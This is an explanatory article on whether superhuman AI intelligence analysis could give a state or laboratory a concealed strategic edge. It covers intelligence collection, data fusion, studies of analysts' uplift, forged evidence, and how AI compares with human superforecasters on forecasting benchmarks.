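# Superhuman AI in intelligence analysis and strategic planning as a hidden advantage

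## What does it mean for better analysis to be a hidden advantage?

Intelligence analysis turns collected information into judgments about what is true and what will probably happen next. Governments rely on it in wars, negotiations and crises, and companies do a version of it when they study their competitors. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that did this work better than the best human teams would give its owner an edge over everyone who had the same information. The owner would need no new satellite or weapon to benefit, and outsiders might see only a run of good decisions. Nobody has publicly documented a secret lead of this kind, so people have to argue from indirect evidence about whether one could exist and how long it could last.

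Here, "the holder" means the state or laboratory that secretly uses the superior AI, and "the rival" means the government or other outsider that would want to know about it.

### From collection to decision

Leaders cannot sit in on another government's cabinet meetings or inspect its missiles, so they rely on an intelligence service to learn about them. *AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, divides this work into sensing the world and making sense of it, usually called collection and analysis.

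The U.S. Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works*, an official guide to the 18 American intelligence organisations, divides the work more finely, into six steps. Policymakers set the priorities (planning). Agencies gather raw material (collection), and specialists decode, translate and index it (processing). Analysts then weigh the material, add context and write an assessment, often with alternative scenarios (analysis). The assessment goes to leaders, who decide what to do (dissemination), and the agencies review how accurate and useful their work was (evaluation). In practice, the steps don't always run in this order. A minister's question about a report, or a gap that an analyst notices, can send everyone back to collection.

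Intelligence analysts work with several types of raw material. Signals intelligence is intercepted communications and other electronic signals. Imagery intelligence is pictures of objects and places from cameras, radar and similar sensors. Open-source intelligence is information that anyone can obtain, from newspapers and broadcasts to commercial databases. Human intelligence comes from people, including recruited spies. An assessment that draws on every available type is "all-source", according to *What is Intelligence?*, a page from ODNI, the office that coordinates the American intelligence agencies.

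Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, expect the automation of military intelligence to be among the first geopolitical advantages that advanced AI brings. They have in mind a system for data fusion, which means combining different kinds of data to answer one question. The system would bring satellite images, phone-location traces, social media and written documents into a single store that an official could question directly. Most of this data is already abundant, they argue, but there are too few people to make sense of it.

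Decision support goes beyond analysis by advising leaders on their options, the likely responses and the consequences, while leaving the choice to them. The two overlap, since ODNI counts judging the probable outcomes of proposed policies as part of intelligence. *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, identifies one promising use of AI for each. AI could track indicators of conflict risk more accurately by drawing on more data. It could also set out possible outcomes immediately after a shock, especially in regions that intelligence services usually neglect.

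Some use of AI in intelligence analysis is already routine. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects "AI co-workers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the agency tested 300 AI projects in one year, and that its new assistants are meant to draft assessments, check findings and spot trends while people keep the important decisions. This doesn't imply a superhuman lead, but it does mean that a much better model would arrive in an organisation already set up to use it.

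### Three different secrets

"Secret AI" can mean that outsiders don't know the model exists, don't know how good it is, or don't know what its owner uses it for. The owner can lose one of these secrets and keep the others.

A developer could in principle hide a model's existence, since it may use the model only internally for the model's whole lifetime, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. Whether developers would do this with their best systems is a matter of opinion. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Interviewees also said that secrecy is hard to keep because staff leak milestones and firms need revenue and like to boast. These are guesses from a small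 group about models that do AI research, so they apply only loosely to intelligence work.

Quality is easier to hide, because a laboratory can be famous and still release something weaker than its best model. According to one interviewee, a laboratory can do this by training a large model and never selling access to it, partly because competitors could copy its abilities by training on its outputs. The laboratory instead uses the large model to train cheaper ones, a process called distillation, and sells those. Outsiders who test the product learn only the minimum that the laboratory can do, and have to guess how much better its best model is. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internally used systems, notes that developers tell the public what released systems can do at about the time of release, but that it is unclear whether they assess internal systems in the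 same way. It adds that developers may discover what an internal system can do only by working with it, which means that the holder of such a system could be unsure how large its own lead is.

The way a model is used can also stay hidden. A company may publish a model's name and test scores but not the questions that its executives, or a government client, put to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists strategic planning among the kinds of scarce expertise that companies would want to automate. It also argues that some applications are too strategically important to expose. The incentive for secrecy is clear, but no observed case supports the argument.

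The CIA's announcement shows that an agency can reveal one of these secrets and keep the others. Foreign services now know that the agency has AI that can write an intelligence report unaided, but they learn little from this about how the report would compare with a good analyst's, or which countries and decisions the agency would use the AI for. A well-known laboratory could plausibly hold a hidden advantage for the same reason. It would have revealed long ago that it had such AI, but it could still hide how good the AI's analysis was and what it was used for.

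### Signatures, and what "superhuman" means

A signature is anything an outsider can observe that points to a capability or its use, such as a leaked memo, an unusual purchase of computer chips, or a diplomatic move that came suspiciously early. Intelligence agencies also use the word more narrowly, for the physical characteristics that let a sensor identify a target, such as the radar return of a particular aircraft.

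A low-signature advantage is a capability that its owner can use repeatedly while outsiders get little evidence that it exists. Better analysis is a candidate mainly because it can run on data the holder already has. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have a strong signature. In *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, written for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Rehman (2025) recalls that Washington learned of a secret Soviet atomic test in Kazakhstan when paper filters on British and American weather aircraft caught radioactive particles in the days and weeks after the explosion. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the test had happened until they saw corroborating material. Rehman doubts that anything like those filters will exist when the first superintelligent AI goes into service.

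Rehman writes about superintelligence, which he defines as AI that surpasses humans in every cognitive field. "Superhuman" is a much weaker standard, meaning better than the best human teams at a particular task. A system could be superhuman at finding missile launchers in satellite images and mediocre at advising a foreign minister. Chess programs have been superhuman in this sense for decades. The comparison is with the best teams because beating an average analyst would not help a well-staffed government much. The task also includes its deadline. If a good team needs a month to reach a judgment and the minister must act within days, a system that reaches the same judgment in time outperforms the team.

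### Two states watch a third

Suppose a state starts moving troops toward a border. It may be preparing to attack, holding a large exercise, or bluffing. Two other governments want to know which, and they have the same satellite images, intercepts and public records. One, the holder, has superhuman AI analysis, and the other, the rival, has capable human analysts with ordinary software.

The example simplifies by giving both governments identical files, though this is less far-fetched than it would have been a generation ago. Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, notes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that good satellite imagery is free on the internet and that anyone can order commercial pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Mulligan also expects AI to make technical collection cheaper for everyone. States still have very unequal access to intercepts, but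 the example ignores this so that any difference between the two governments has to come from analysis.

Both governments can count trucks on a bridge, but the one with superhuman AI has an advantage in working out what the trucks mean. Amy Zegart, a Stanford scholar of intelligence, said in a 2021 Stanford HAI interview, *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, that algorithms were good at counting the trucks but could not determine their meaning. A superhuman system might connect the trucks with a change in railway timetables, a regional hospital's order for blood supplies, and a drop in radio traffic from units that normally transmit often. The rival has the same information, but its analysts may not get to it until next week, or may never think to connect it.

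An example with invented numbers shows why weak clues matter. Suppose both governments start with a 10 per cent chance of attack, which is odds of 1 to 9. Both then find two strong clues, each three times as likely to appear before an attack as before an exercise. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, the odds triple twice and reach 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. The holder's system also finds five weak clues, each only one and a half times as likely before an attack and too weak on its own to justify alerting a minister. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, which raises the holder's estimate to 88 per cent.

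The calculation assumes that the clues are independent. If all five follow from a single order to the railways, they amount to one clue, and the right figure is 60 per cent. A system that missed this would be overconfident, so superhuman analysis has to be better at recognising when one piece of evidence repeats another, as well as at finding more evidence.

The holder might therefore gain several days' warning, or a sounder estimate on the same day. It might also judge better how the mobilising state would respond to a public accusation, a quiet offer or a troop movement of the holder's own. Warning alone can be very valuable. Gregory Treverton recalls in Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles* that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix sent warnings that nobody followed up amid too many other threat reports. The information was available, but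 the analysis failed. Hindsight makes such failures look easier to avoid than they were, because after an attack everyone knows which reports to read.

The lead would last only as long as the rival lacked a comparable system. Mulligan compares this to betting on horse races in the 1980s, when gamblers with data and statistical models made enormous profits by beating bettors who relied on experience. Once every serious bettor had such models, the odds reflected their predictions and the advantage disappeared.

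### What nobody collected

Better analysis cannot recover a fact that left no trace in the files. If the mobilising state's president told two generals the date of the attack in a room without a microphone, neither government knows the date. The holder might infer a likely week from fuel deliveries, but that is a forecast with a margin of error. Mulligan argues that however much AI improves, only human sources will be able to supply a "critical residual", including foreign leaders' intentions and information on computers not connected to any network. He is a former spy arguing that spies still matter, but his examples are hard to dispute, at least where a plan exists only in a few people's heads.

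Treverton, who helped run the production of the main American intelligence estimates, separates puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has an answer that somebody lacks, such as how many missiles the Soviet Union had, while a mystery has no answer yet because the outcome depends on future choices and events. In the mobilisation, the number of brigades that have moved is a puzzle, which the holder may solve before the rival does. Whether they will cross the border may be a mystery even to the president who sent them, if he means to decide after seeing how others react. Superhuman analysis could give a better-founded probability that they will cross and a clearer list of what the decision depends on, but it could not offer certainty.

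The files may also contain fakes. Mulligan imagines a state that hides its real telephone calls among ten times as many AI-generated ones, which no eavesdropper can tell from the real calls. A superhuman system might catch imperfect fakes by checking them against images and public records. To identify fakes as perfect as those Mulligan imagines, it would need an insider who knew which calls had taken place. The system's holder could look for such a person or point a satellite somewhere new, and a better system would give better advice on where to look. But the advantage would then depend on collecting new information as well as on analysis, and others might notice the search.

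### Evidence without a known case

There is no documented holder of this advantage to study, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. Tests of current systems measure how well AI finds and combines information and forecasts events when somebody can check the answer. These tests are direct evidence of capability, but only for systems that testers can access, which excludes secret models. A strong public result therefore makes a stronger private system more plausible but doesn't prove that one exists.

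Governments have concealed information advantages and acted on them before. The best-documented case is Ultra, the British name from 1941 for the intelligence that the Allies obtained by breaking high-level enemy ciphers in the Second World War. Ultra gave the Allies messages they could not otherwise have read, whereas the holder in the mobilisation example reads the same files as everyone else. The two cases are therefore more alike in how the secret is kept than in where the advantage comes from. The historical record is also skewed, because historians can write only about secrets that eventually came out.

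Formal models assume that a secret resource exists, assign a probability that it will survive each use, and calculate when its owner should use it or save it. Such a model can show that waiting is the better choice under stated conditions, but not whether a real owner would face those conditions.

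## What can AI extract from data that has already been collected?

Intelligence agencies hold more recordings, pictures and documents than their staff can examine. AI can get through this backlog faster than people, and it may also uncover facts that no analyst would have found. The second ability matters more for a hidden advantage, because a rival can make up for slower work by hiring more people or starting earlier, but it cannot plan around a fact it doesn't know the files contain.

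### Reading, looking and linking

Work on intercepts begins with translating messages and sorting them by how much they deserve an analyst's attention. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a programme that identifies speakers and translates automatically in more than 90 languages, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American national-security outlet. Analysts can then sort millions of intercepts and focus on the relevant few.

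A good linguist with enough time could translate a single message, so the gain from using software is speed. Across a whole collection, that speed can uncover information the agency would otherwise miss. An agency that has linguists for one call in a hundred learns nothing from the other 99. In the mobilisation example, one of those 99 might contain a railway clerk's complaint about cancelled trains. Software that translates all hundred calls, even roughly, gives the agency a chance of finding it.

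Triage software can also rank an important call as trivial, in which case nobody listens to it or learns of the mistake. An agency can estimate how often this happens by having linguists check a random sample of the rejected calls, though this takes up some of the time the software saved.

Software detects objects such as vehicles and aircraft in imagery, and finds changes by comparing pictures of the same place on different dates. Project Maven, an American military programme, applies such computer vision to pictures and video from operations. Here too the gain is mostly speed, but speed also lets a team cover more places, and a team that watches ten airfields cannot notice a change at an eleventh. Newer models are also more flexible. *Earth AI* (2025), a Google paper on models for geographic data, reports leading results at finding objects that a user describes in ordinary words. An analyst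 with such a model would not need a separate detector for each type of equipment.

Working out where someone took a photograph adds a fact that the file did not contain. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes 500 geolocation tests that the investigators' group Bellingcat ran in June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini-high did best, but Google Lens, an image-search tool that investigators already relied on, beat most of the other models. Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later with newer models, including GPT-5, but even those are now old. The tests compared tools only with one another, so they don't show how any of them would do against the best human investigators.

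Comparisons with trained military analysts can be very small. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes a pilot study with four image analysts from the Brazilian air force, and attributes the small number to how few people have the necessary training. Four people are enough to test whether a tool is usable, but not to establish that it is better than the best human teams. An air force that could assemble a larger group would have little reason to publish the result.

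The next step is to connect people, places and organisations across documents. *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) describes deepCOM, a German tool for this. Its search accepts whole questions and handles different spellings of the same Arabic name, whereas an ordinary keyword search ranks texts by how often the chosen words appear. Its summaries are between a third and a half as long as the original reports. Its named entity recognition labels times, places, organisations and people, and can put the places on a map. It sometimes labelled people as places, and three soldiers who tried the tool stopped using the labels because of errors like this.

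A small error rate becomes serious when software compares every record with every other. An analyst could work through the 1,225 pairs that fifty documents form, but only a machine could compare the roughly 500 billion pairs in a million records. If the machine wrongly links one pair in a million, somebody has to separate 500,000 false connections from the real ones.

### Fusion and rival explanations

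Data fusion can do more than speed up analysis, because it can reveal answers that no single source contains. In the mobilisation example, the blood order and the railway timetables meant little until the system connected them.

There is some public evidence that combining data in this way works. *Earth AI* reports that combining models of imagery, population and environment gave more accurate predictions than using one type of data. It also describes an agent, built on Google's Gemini model, that breaks a complicated question into steps and chooses a model for each one. The agent can, for example, look for regions that have both a high short-term risk of flooding and a vulnerable population. These are the builders' own results, and they apply only partly to armies, which, unlike floods, try to hide from satellites.

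Kruus and colleagues describe the military version as "CIA analysts in a data-center". They expect competition between states to depend on how much the best models cost as well as on how capable they are. Cost matters because it limits how often an official can use them. A human team might study one suspicious garrison in depth, while an official with a cheap system could check every garrison in the country each morning.

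After fusing the data, the analyst tests rival hypotheses by listing possible explanations, working out what evidence to expect if each were true, and looking for evidence that fits one much better than the others. The sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed at least 86 people, shows why this is hard. Western governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped the nerve agent. Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit an insurgent store of it. Victims with symptoms of sarin poisoning fit both accounts, so more reports of them would not help the analyst choose between the two. Remains of a chemical bomb would favour the Western account, and the wreckage of a chemical store would favour the Syrian one.

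AI could propose explanations that the team had overlooked and check each one against every document. That would produce new knowledge in the full sense. A mistaken but fluent explanation could also do the most damage here, because a language model can write a convincing case for either side.

### Experiments on the gain

An uplift study, which tests how much AI improves people's work, is a direct way to measure the benefit. Kruus and colleagues ran one, which they call preliminary, and proposed a taxonomy of the "ground truth questions" that automated intelligence will answer. Ground truth normally means the facts used to check an answer. *First paper on governing automated OSINT and scoping an institutional home*, a Manifund funding request by one of the co-authors, says that their paper was still in review at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, and that the reviewers' criticisms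 were fixable. The request also claims that general-purpose models already do open-source analysis well, but a preliminary study with unresolved criticisms is weak evidence for that.

Nitzl and colleagues tested deepCOM on the Khan Shaykhun case. They recruited 30 German soldiers from a master's programme in intelligence and security, and excluded one for technical reasons. They randomly assigned 14 of the rest to use the AI functions and 15 to use a keyword search. Both groups had the same 50 news articles, some of them in French, Russian, Arabic or Persian. About a third were useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third were distractions that contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

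The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer questions and cite a source for each answer, then five minutes to judge how likely various statements were. Seven experienced military analysts did the same tasks without AI or a time limit, taking an average of 3 hours and 49 minutes. The researchers treated the experts' answers as correct.

Soldiers with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and those without it scored 11.5. The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the town or how many people the gas had harmed. On questions that needed longer, argued answers, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The AI group's probability estimates were also closer to the experts', but this difference only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The soldiers with AI were no more confident in their judgments than the others.

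Nitzl and colleagues conclude that AI helps less as questions become more complex and ambiguous. The data are consistent with this conclusion but don't establish it. The AI group scored higher on the argued questions too, and a study with so few participants could easily miss a moderate benefit. Some of those questions also came late in the test, when both groups were running out of time. And deepCOM mainly searched, summarised and labelled text, so its results don't show the limits of newer systems.

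The researchers also compare the experts' time with the soldiers' half hour and infer that AI can save time. The comparison is weak because the group without AI had the same half hour and the experts were free to be thorough. One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company with a commercial interest in the subject.

A bigger problem for studying superhuman AI is that the experiment used expert opinion as the standard, so a participant who noticed something all the experts missed would get no credit for it. The experiment could show that AI helps novices come closer to experts, but it could not have detected analysis better than the experts' own.

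A test of superhuman analysis needs answers that don't depend on what experts think. One way to get them is to invent a case, so that its designers know the truth about it. Baloyi, Siphambili and colleagues (2026) created a fictional organisation, the CtrlZ Society, with social media posts, a discussion thread, a blog and a code repository, and gave the material to models from eight families, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. But the designers of an invented case also choose which clues to include, so the material may be tidier than a real agency's files. Researchers can also ask for forecasts and check them against later events.

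### What the agencies report

An intelligence agency could run a better test than any of these by giving its old files on crises whose outcomes it now knows to a model that has never seen those outcomes. Most of what the agencies have made public is a list of uses, which outsiders cannot check.

In April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis disclosed that the agency had produced a report written by AI. Neither Semafor nor The Decoder says what the report was about or whether its judgments proved right. The agency also tested 300 projects in areas such as data processing and translation, where the gain is mainly speed, but that number doesn't show how many worked well enough to keep.

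The CIA also has Osiris, a platform for open-source intelligence. According to The Cipher Brief, it uses language models to summarise large amounts of public material and lets analysts ask a chatbot about the results. The article reports that Randy Nixon, a former head of the agency's open-source work, believes such advances make public information the first source for analysts to try. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) argues that there is now too much public information for manual analysis to be enough.

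The same article reports that software now does much of the video analysis that once required people to watch a great deal of footage, and that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. It doesn't give an error rate for those products. It also says that in Operation Epic Fury, a 38-day American air campaign against Iran, AI combined targeting data to support strikes on roughly 13,000 targets. That is more than 340 a day, which suggests that AI was combining data on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many targets the analysts had identified correctly.

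Britain has disclosed less about its own use of AI. Semafor reports that MI6, the foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024, but gives no details. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), which addresses how to communicate trust and uncertainty when AI has contributed to intelligence.

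Ellis has said that China has made significant technological gains and that the CIA needs AI to keep its lead in intelligence. An official who wants support for his agency's AI would say this however good China's analysis was. Mulligan recalls that the CIA was already worried about Soviet work on "artificial-intelligence" in 1964, and that one of the systems it reported on assessed the severity of burns.

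### Checking the answers

Agencies have made less progress in checking AI's conclusions than in producing them. The Cipher Brief describes analysts who may get a machine-generated correlation in seconds, then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment, someone to validate the sources and a superior to approve the product. Ellis has said that analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate and cite AI's output.

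The time needed to check and clear an assessment limits the value of producing it faster. Suppose an assessment takes two days to research and write and three days to check and clear. If AI reduces the first part to a few minutes, the minister still waits three days. The AI's holder could skip some of the checks, but then more of the system's mistakes would reach the minister uncorrected.

AI can do part of the checking as well. deepCOM attaches the source text to its answers, so an analyst can see whether the text supports them, but confirming that an article contains a claim is easier than finding out whether the claim is true. A second model could look for evidence against the first model's conclusion. However, two models that learned from similar data may make the same mistake, in which case their agreement adds little.

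Even a summary can contain errors that are hard to spot. When the German researchers tried other settings for deepCOM's summaries, the model added too much general knowledge from its training. An analyst may mistake this added material for something the source reported. If the material is out of date, it could hide the change the analyst is looking for.

### Noise, forgeries and planted evidence

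Collected data is becoming less reliable. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025. After a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until engineers had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services.

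Kamali and colleagues showed 32 American intelligence analysts photographs and AI-generated images of people, with no time limit, and asked which were real. The analysts were right 72 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected from guessing. After 30 minutes of training in the typical flaws of generated images, their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4).

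Most of the improvement came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by about 14 points, so the analysts had been rejecting a good deal of genuine evidence before the training. People who expect fakes start to distrust real pictures, so forgeries can do damage even when they fool no one. The 2024 experiment used pictures of people, so it is only a rough guide to how analysts would do with today's fakes or with satellite images.

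Automatic detectors cannot yet reliably identify fake images. Kamali and colleagues cite F1 scores of 0.41 to 0.77 for leading open-source detectors. The F1 score accounts for both missed fakes and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Cropping, compressing or resizing an image, as social media sites routinely do, makes detectors less accurate. A superhuman system might do much better, but better image generators would make its task harder.

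A government can also plant evidence to mislead a particular opponent. In the mobilisation example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clue appears before 60 per cent of attacks and 20 per cent of exercises. As before, two such clues raise the estimated chance of an attack from 10 to 50 per cent. Now suppose that the mobilising state fakes the clue in half the cases where it would not appear naturally. The clue then appears before 80 per cent of attacks and 60 per cent of exercises, and two such clues raise the estimate only to about 16 per cent, even if the holder knows exactly how often the state fakes the clue.

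Fusing sources is the holder's best defence against forged data, because a forger has to keep them all consistent. To fake preparations for an attack, a state would need to make railway timetables, hospital orders and radio traffic agree with each other and with pictures from commercial satellites it doesn't control. The more sources the holder's system compares, the harder this becomes. Data from years ago is safer still, because nobody could have designed it to fool a system that didn't yet exist, though it may contain forgeries meant for human readers.

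This defence is weaker against a state that wants to look harmless, because that state can hold a real exercise in the same area and use it to launch the attack. Most of the evidence for the exercise would then be genuine, and the system would have to find the few preparations that an exercise does not need.

Mulligan argues, partly through his example of the fake telephone calls, that all this noise makes human sources more valuable. His claim is about the value of each additional source. Agencies might recruit fewer spies and get better intelligence from AI than from any of them, but one more well-placed agent could still be decisive because every serious power would have good technical collection.

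His own article gives some of the best reasons for doubt. An agent who has lost access to secrets but wants to keep the income can give a language model some names, an organisation chart and his past reports, and have it write plausible new ones. Making convincing false photographs and documents used to require an intelligence agency's help, but now requires only widely available software. AI also makes meeting a real agent more dangerous, because it can search camera recordings for people who cross paths with a suspected intelligence officer.

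Mulligan suggests AI could also help vet agents. He cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Even at 98 per cent accuracy, if 50 of 1,000 agents were lying, it would catch 49 of them and wrongly flag 19 honest ones, so more than a quarter of the agents it flagged would be honest.

A fabricator can also use AI to build his story from the same public record that the holder's system would use to check it. His report will then agree with the other evidence because he copied it, and a careless system would count this as confirmation. He cannot easily supply a detail that is missing from the record and later turns out to be true. Mulligan's argument is therefore convincing for agents who have supplied such details for years, but much weaker for a new volunteer, whose story may now be harder for an agency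 to test.

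## Does AI forecast political and military events better than people?

The best AI systems of 2026 do about as well as very good human forecasters on public questions that resolve within a few months. There is much less evidence about wars, coups and other crises, and the one paper that claims that AI clearly forecasts them better than people do does not establish it.

### Scoring a forecast

An analyst who calls an attack 70 per cent likely isn't necessarily wrong if no attack comes, so researchers judge forecasters over many questions. They look partly at calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. Of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent happen.

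The usual measure of overall forecasting accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 or 0.49. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a "proper" scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. Suppose an analyst thinks an attack is 70 per cent likely. If she says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 90 per cent to get the minister's attention, it worsens to 0.25, the same as if she had said 50 per cent.

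Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. Suppose 10 of 100 mobilisations end in an attack. An analyst who says 10 per cent every time is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better), but doesn't help the minister tell which mobilisations are more likely to end in an attack. Another analyst says 80 per cent for ten of the mobilisations, eight of which lead to attacks, and 2 per cent for the other 90, two of which do. She is also well calibrated, and scores 0.036.

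### Why superforecasters are the yardstick

In 2010 the US government launched the Aggregative Contingent Estimation tournament, in which teams competed to find the best ways of collecting and combining people's probability estimates for geopolitical events, as *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) recounts. Researchers called the most accurate participants superforecasters. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell 300 days in advance which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Superforecasters became the usual benchmark because their accuracy had been measured on the kind of question that governments ask.

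An AI that matches superforecasters has not necessarily matched government intelligence analysts, who can read secret material such as intercepts. Superforecasters work from public information, and people still dispute whether they beat those analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, acknowledged that imprecise wording on the company's website had added to the confusion about a 2013–14 comparison of the two groups.

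### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Software generates the others from databases on subjects such as armed conflict, economics and share prices.

In 2024 superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public 0.121, and the best language model without access to the crowd's forecasts 0.136, according to *Foresight Arena* (2026); lower scores are better. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

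The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, suggests that AI caught up slightly earlier than that central estimate. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

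The announcement doesn't give the number of questions or the gap in scores. It gives a one-sided p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41 per cent of the time if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The values for the other leading systems, from xAI and Google DeepMind, were between 0.14 and 0.16. These figures don't show a difference in accuracy, though one could still exist. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

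The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, on different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for question difficulty, but the institute admits that this comparison becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* argues that a fair test would give people and AI the same questions and information at the same time, under the same rules. The argument is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in the answer.

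Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecaster on the market questions. Those questions often concern one-off events, so they seem closer to intelligence work than forecasting a share price does. However, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and copying it earns a good score. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had beaten that price, after correcting for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest. A forecast that only matches a public price gives a government no advantage over a rival, who can look it up too. But secret intelligence questions usually have no market price, so this result doesn't show how well Cassi would do on them.

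### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, comes closer to a fair test. It gives the same new questions to AI systems, which it calls bots, and to a team of its best human forecasters, its Pros, whose forecasts it hides so that the bots cannot copy them. It then compares the Pro team's combined forecasts with those of a team of top bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own research and about 80 outside sources, reports the earlier results, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the latest. On Metaculus's scale, which is different from the Brier score, zero means the two teams were equally accurate and a negative score means the Pros did better.

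| Season | Bot team's score against Pros | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | 95% interval −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

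According to Metaculus, the spring 2026 comparison used 99 questions and ten professional forecasters ("Pros"). The Pros did better than the bots on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. The confidence interval for the gap is consistent with a modest lead for either side. The gap was even smaller in the summer, though four of the ten Pros beat every individual bot.

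Pros use language models in their research, so the tournaments compare autonomous bots with experts who have AI help. This is also the comparison that would matter to a rival government whose analysts have ordinary AI tools.

In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times reported that hundreds of people and bots entered, and that the humans were not necessarily the world's best. The Cup has about fifty questions, and luck plays a large part, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. A ranking alone does not show the margin of victory or a confidence interval. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches.

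Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, so a rival government can build one too. A hidden advantage would require a system that is much better than the public ones, or one that uses information the rival lacks.

The AIs' strength seems to come largely from research. An agent from Preseen, another forecasting company, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer one Metaculus question and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another. Telling the Future estimates that AI can do a week of a human forecaster's research in half an hour, but notes that AI sometimes misapplies probability or misses connections that people make.

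### How a good score can mislead

Some researchers test AI on past events so they don't have to wait for the results. But the outcome can leak to the model through its training data, or through a search for old articles that returns a page updated after the event. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that models cannot reliably ignore what they know, even when told to.

When an AI system is tested on past questions, even a small leak of the answers can make it appear to beat human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that its builders call indistinguishable from superforecasters. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the system scored 0.108 on two old rounds of ForecastBench, against the superforecasters' 0.111 (lower is better). Its builders acknowledged possible leaks in 1.65 per cent of search results. But one question can involve many searches,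 and leaked answers to just 3 per cent of questions would account for the whole lead.

Forecasters can score well on easy questions with little skill. Most governments survive any given month, so if only 5 per cent of the coups in a set of questions happen, a forecaster who says 5 per cent every time scores about 0.05. That looks far better than the superforecasters' 0.081 on ForecastBench, but it requires only knowing the average. A score is informative only when compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions, or after a sound adjustment for difficulty.

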